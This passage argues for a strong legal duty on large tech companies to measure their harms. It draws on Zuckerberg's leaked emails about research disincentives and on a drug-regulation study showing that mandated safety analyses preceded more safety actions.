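The emails are strong evidence that bad publicity can make a company reconsider research. They do little to weaken the case for a legal duty, because Zuckerberg wrote them in response to a leak, a year before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. He complained that a company that studies its harms looks worse than one that doesn't. A duty that applies to every large company removes some of that disadvantage, but only if it requires real measurement. A company that can comply with a few general paragraphs still has reason to avoid an experiment whose results might end up in court, especially after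 the American verdicts of 2026.

Drug regulation suggests what a stricter duty might achieve. Mooghali and colleagues found that later safety actions were more common for cancer drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies. Regulators may have demanded the analyses for the drugs that worried them most, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, the requirement meant that these makers could not avoid evidence of harm by choosing not to look for it.
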